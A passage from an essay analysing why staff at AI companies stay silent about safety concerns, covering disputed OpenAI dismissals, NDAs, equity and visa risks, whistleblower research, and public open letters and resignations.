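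Twenty House Democrats have asked OpenAI some of these questions, Constantin reports. They gave it until 13 November to explain what the three had shared and with whom, and to say whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Even a full answer might not show why OpenAI fired the three, since a company can discover a real breach and also be glad to lose the person responsible.

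Whistleblower law is a poor fit for this dispute. METR and Redwood are not government agencies, and neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects conversations with outside evaluators. To use either law, the researchers would probably have to show that OpenAI was really punishing them for something they had told managers.

OpenAI also fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The product was AI erotica on ChatGPT, the radio station KFGO reports. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex and that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false". Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation. Her former colleagues can't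 easily rule it out either, so anyone with a similar concern has to guess what would happen to them if they raised it.

### How a valid rule can silence people

A lawful rule on handling information can discourage people from saying things that the rule allows. A company has good reason to stop staff from giving model designs to outsiders. But an evaluator can't judge a safety test without some internal detail, so staff who work with evaluators constantly have to decide how much they may share. If they don't know where the limit is and could lose their jobs for crossing it, they will stay well short of it.

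The risk also builds up for anyone who often talks to outsiders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher has 50 conversations a year with evaluators, and that each carries an independent 1% chance of the company later calling it a violation. The chance that the company calls at least one of them a violation is about 40%. If a clearer rule cut the risk per conversation to 0.1%, that chance would fall to about 5%. Without a clearer rule, the researcher can reduce the risk only by talking less.

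Korbak and colleagues make a similar complaint. They write that if conduct that was normal a month earlier can now lead to sudden dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They ask the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI says its policies were already clear, but that it agrees with the recommendations. It could explain the rules to staff without discussing what the three did.

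A written procedure would probably help more here than a better NDA. It could list which organisations staff may talk to and what they may share, and name someone who can approve anything else in writing within a day. But it would also give the company more control over what evaluators hear, including information that is embarrassing rather than secret.

The letter's claim that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak is harder to assess. The researchers had already left OpenAI when they made it, and nobody has published figures on whether staff there now talk less to outsiders. The claim is still plausible, because staff learned from the dismissals how severe the penalty could be but very little about how to avoid it.

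OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal. The case could have warned staff that OpenAI takes such sharing seriously, but it could also mean that staff and managers have disagreed for years about what staff may share.

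### Reasons that have nothing to do with a contract

Research on other industries suggests that people would still fear for their careers. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82% of cases with a named employee whistleblower, the person alleged that they lost their job, quit under duress or had their duties significantly changed as a result. This is well above the 43–57% in the 30 case studies described earlier, perhaps because the 82% figure includes allegations and excludes anonymous whistleblowers.

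Dyck and colleagues also found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% elsewhere. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, but the gap suggests that some employees who know about wrongdoing will report it if the reward makes up for the risk. An AI employee who warns about a dangerous but lawful model can expect no such reward.

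AI employees also have an unusual amount to lose. A dismissed employee normally loses their unvested equity, the part they would have earned by staying. For an engineer on the median Anthropic pay cited earlier, losing two years of unvested shares would cost about $557,000, as much as a full year's pay, though a new employer might make up some of it. This loss follows from the dismissal itself, so the company doesn't need to threaten it or write a special clause.

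Some employees who lose their jobs could also lose the right to stay in the country. A foreign engineer on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, normally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. A lawsuit takes much longer than that, so these employees have a reason to avoid even a dispute they would eventually win. There seems to be no research on how often this keeps AI staff quiet.

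Other employees stay quiet out of loyalty. *The Whistleblower's Dilemma and the Fairness–Loyalty Tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) found that people who had just written about the importance of fairness were more willing to report wrongdoing than people who had written about loyalty. The cases were hypothetical, so the result may not predict what people would do at work. Loyalty can also lead people to speak up inside the company. The three OpenAI researchers wrote that the company's mission had been "central to our lives" and presented their letter as a defence of its culture. People who feel this way may try for a long time to persuade managers before they consider telling anyone outside.

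Employees may also expect a report to achieve nothing. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% of them recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an issue with a boss. They most often cited fear of being seen negatively, but some thought that speaking up would make no difference.

AI staff have some grounds for thinking so. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. No contract kept these two employees quiet, but a colleague who saw how executives responded might not bother to warn them next time.

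These reasons overlap, so removing unenforceable terms may free fewer people to speak than the number who fear those terms. Suppose 100 employees have a safety concern. Fear of the contract would be enough to silence 50 of them, and other reasons would be enough to silence 60. The table uses these invented numbers to show how the number freed to speak depends on how many employees are in both groups.

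| Overlap between the two groups | Silent at first | Silent without the terms | People freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who fears the contract also has another reason | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Fear of the contract is unrelated to the other reasons | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| As few people as possible are in both groups | 100 | 60 | 40 |

The first row may best describe current employees, who depend on the company for their jobs, future equity and sometimes visas. In the Movchan Agency survey, most AI workers had kept quiet even in internal meetings, where an NDA doesn't normally apply. The other two rows probably describe former employees better.

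Removing the terms would also achieve more if companies dealt with the other reasons for silence first. In the middle row, halving the number of employees with other reasons, from 60 to 30, would leave 65 silent. Removing the terms would then free 35 of them to speak instead of 20. If a company cancelled its non-disparagement clauses and no more employees spoke up, the clauses might still have been one of the reasons they stayed silent.

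### What AI staff already say in public

AI staff often criticised their industry in public in 2026, which they would rarely have done if all these fears were overwhelming. In July, after the Hugging Face breach, more than a thousand staff of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for a slowdown in developing the most advanced AI, NPR reports. The signatories included 394 OpenAI employees, according to Korbak and colleagues. Only four current OpenAI employees had signed the "right to warn" letter in June 2024, all anonymously.

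The July letter is good evidence that many AI staff will publicly support a cause their employers might find inconvenient. But signing with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than speaking alone, because a company can't easily dismiss that many of its own engineers. Some AI executives were also calling for a slowdown. The staff signed before the October dismissals, so the letter can't show how free they feel to speak out now.

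Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) also counts at least four senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI who resigned publicly in about a week in February. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". According to KFGO, an OpenAI researcher wrote in the New York Times that the company's new advertising strategy for ChatGPT could lead to users being manipulated. Another Anthropic researcher resigned after the Hugging Face breach and gave warnings that caught lawmakers' attention.

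People who resign have already accepted the loss of their salary and unvested equity, so what they say publicly is weak evidence of what current employees feel able to say. It is better evidence of the contracts' effect, because contracts can still apply after someone leaves. Whatever these people had signed did not stop them from publishing general warnings.

| What employees disclosed | Example from 2026 | What happened next |
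|---|---|---|
| A general warning about AI | July open letter | No publicly known punishment for signing |
| Criticism of a known company decision | Essay on advertising in ChatGPT | The researcher had already chosen to leave |
| A specific danger, to executives | Warnings before the Hugging Face breach | Executives said the tests had to move fast |
| Internal information, to outside evaluators | Korbak's work with METR | Dismissal, for disputed reasons |
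| Internal information, to the press | Apparent leak about Astra's design | Leak investigation |

In the first two rows, employees could make their point without revealing anything confidential. The engineer in the earlier cyberattack example could sign open letters about the dangers of AI, and the public would still not know that the company had lied about its test results. The July letter and the February resignations therefore don't show whether AI staff feel free to disclose a specific internal fact like that.

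Staff may struggle to publish specific findings even with the company's knowledge. In an interview with Fortune (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI employees who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. He said the company's communications and lobbying teams increasingly influenced what was considered appropriate to publish. An employee can sign an open letter without those teams' approval.

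Some employees may be disclosing internal facts without the public hearing about it. A regulator that receives a confidential report has good reason not to announce it, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence of silence. Someone also appears to have told The Information about Astra's design despite the risk. While looking for that person, OpenAI asked to see the phones of three researchers who say they were not involved.
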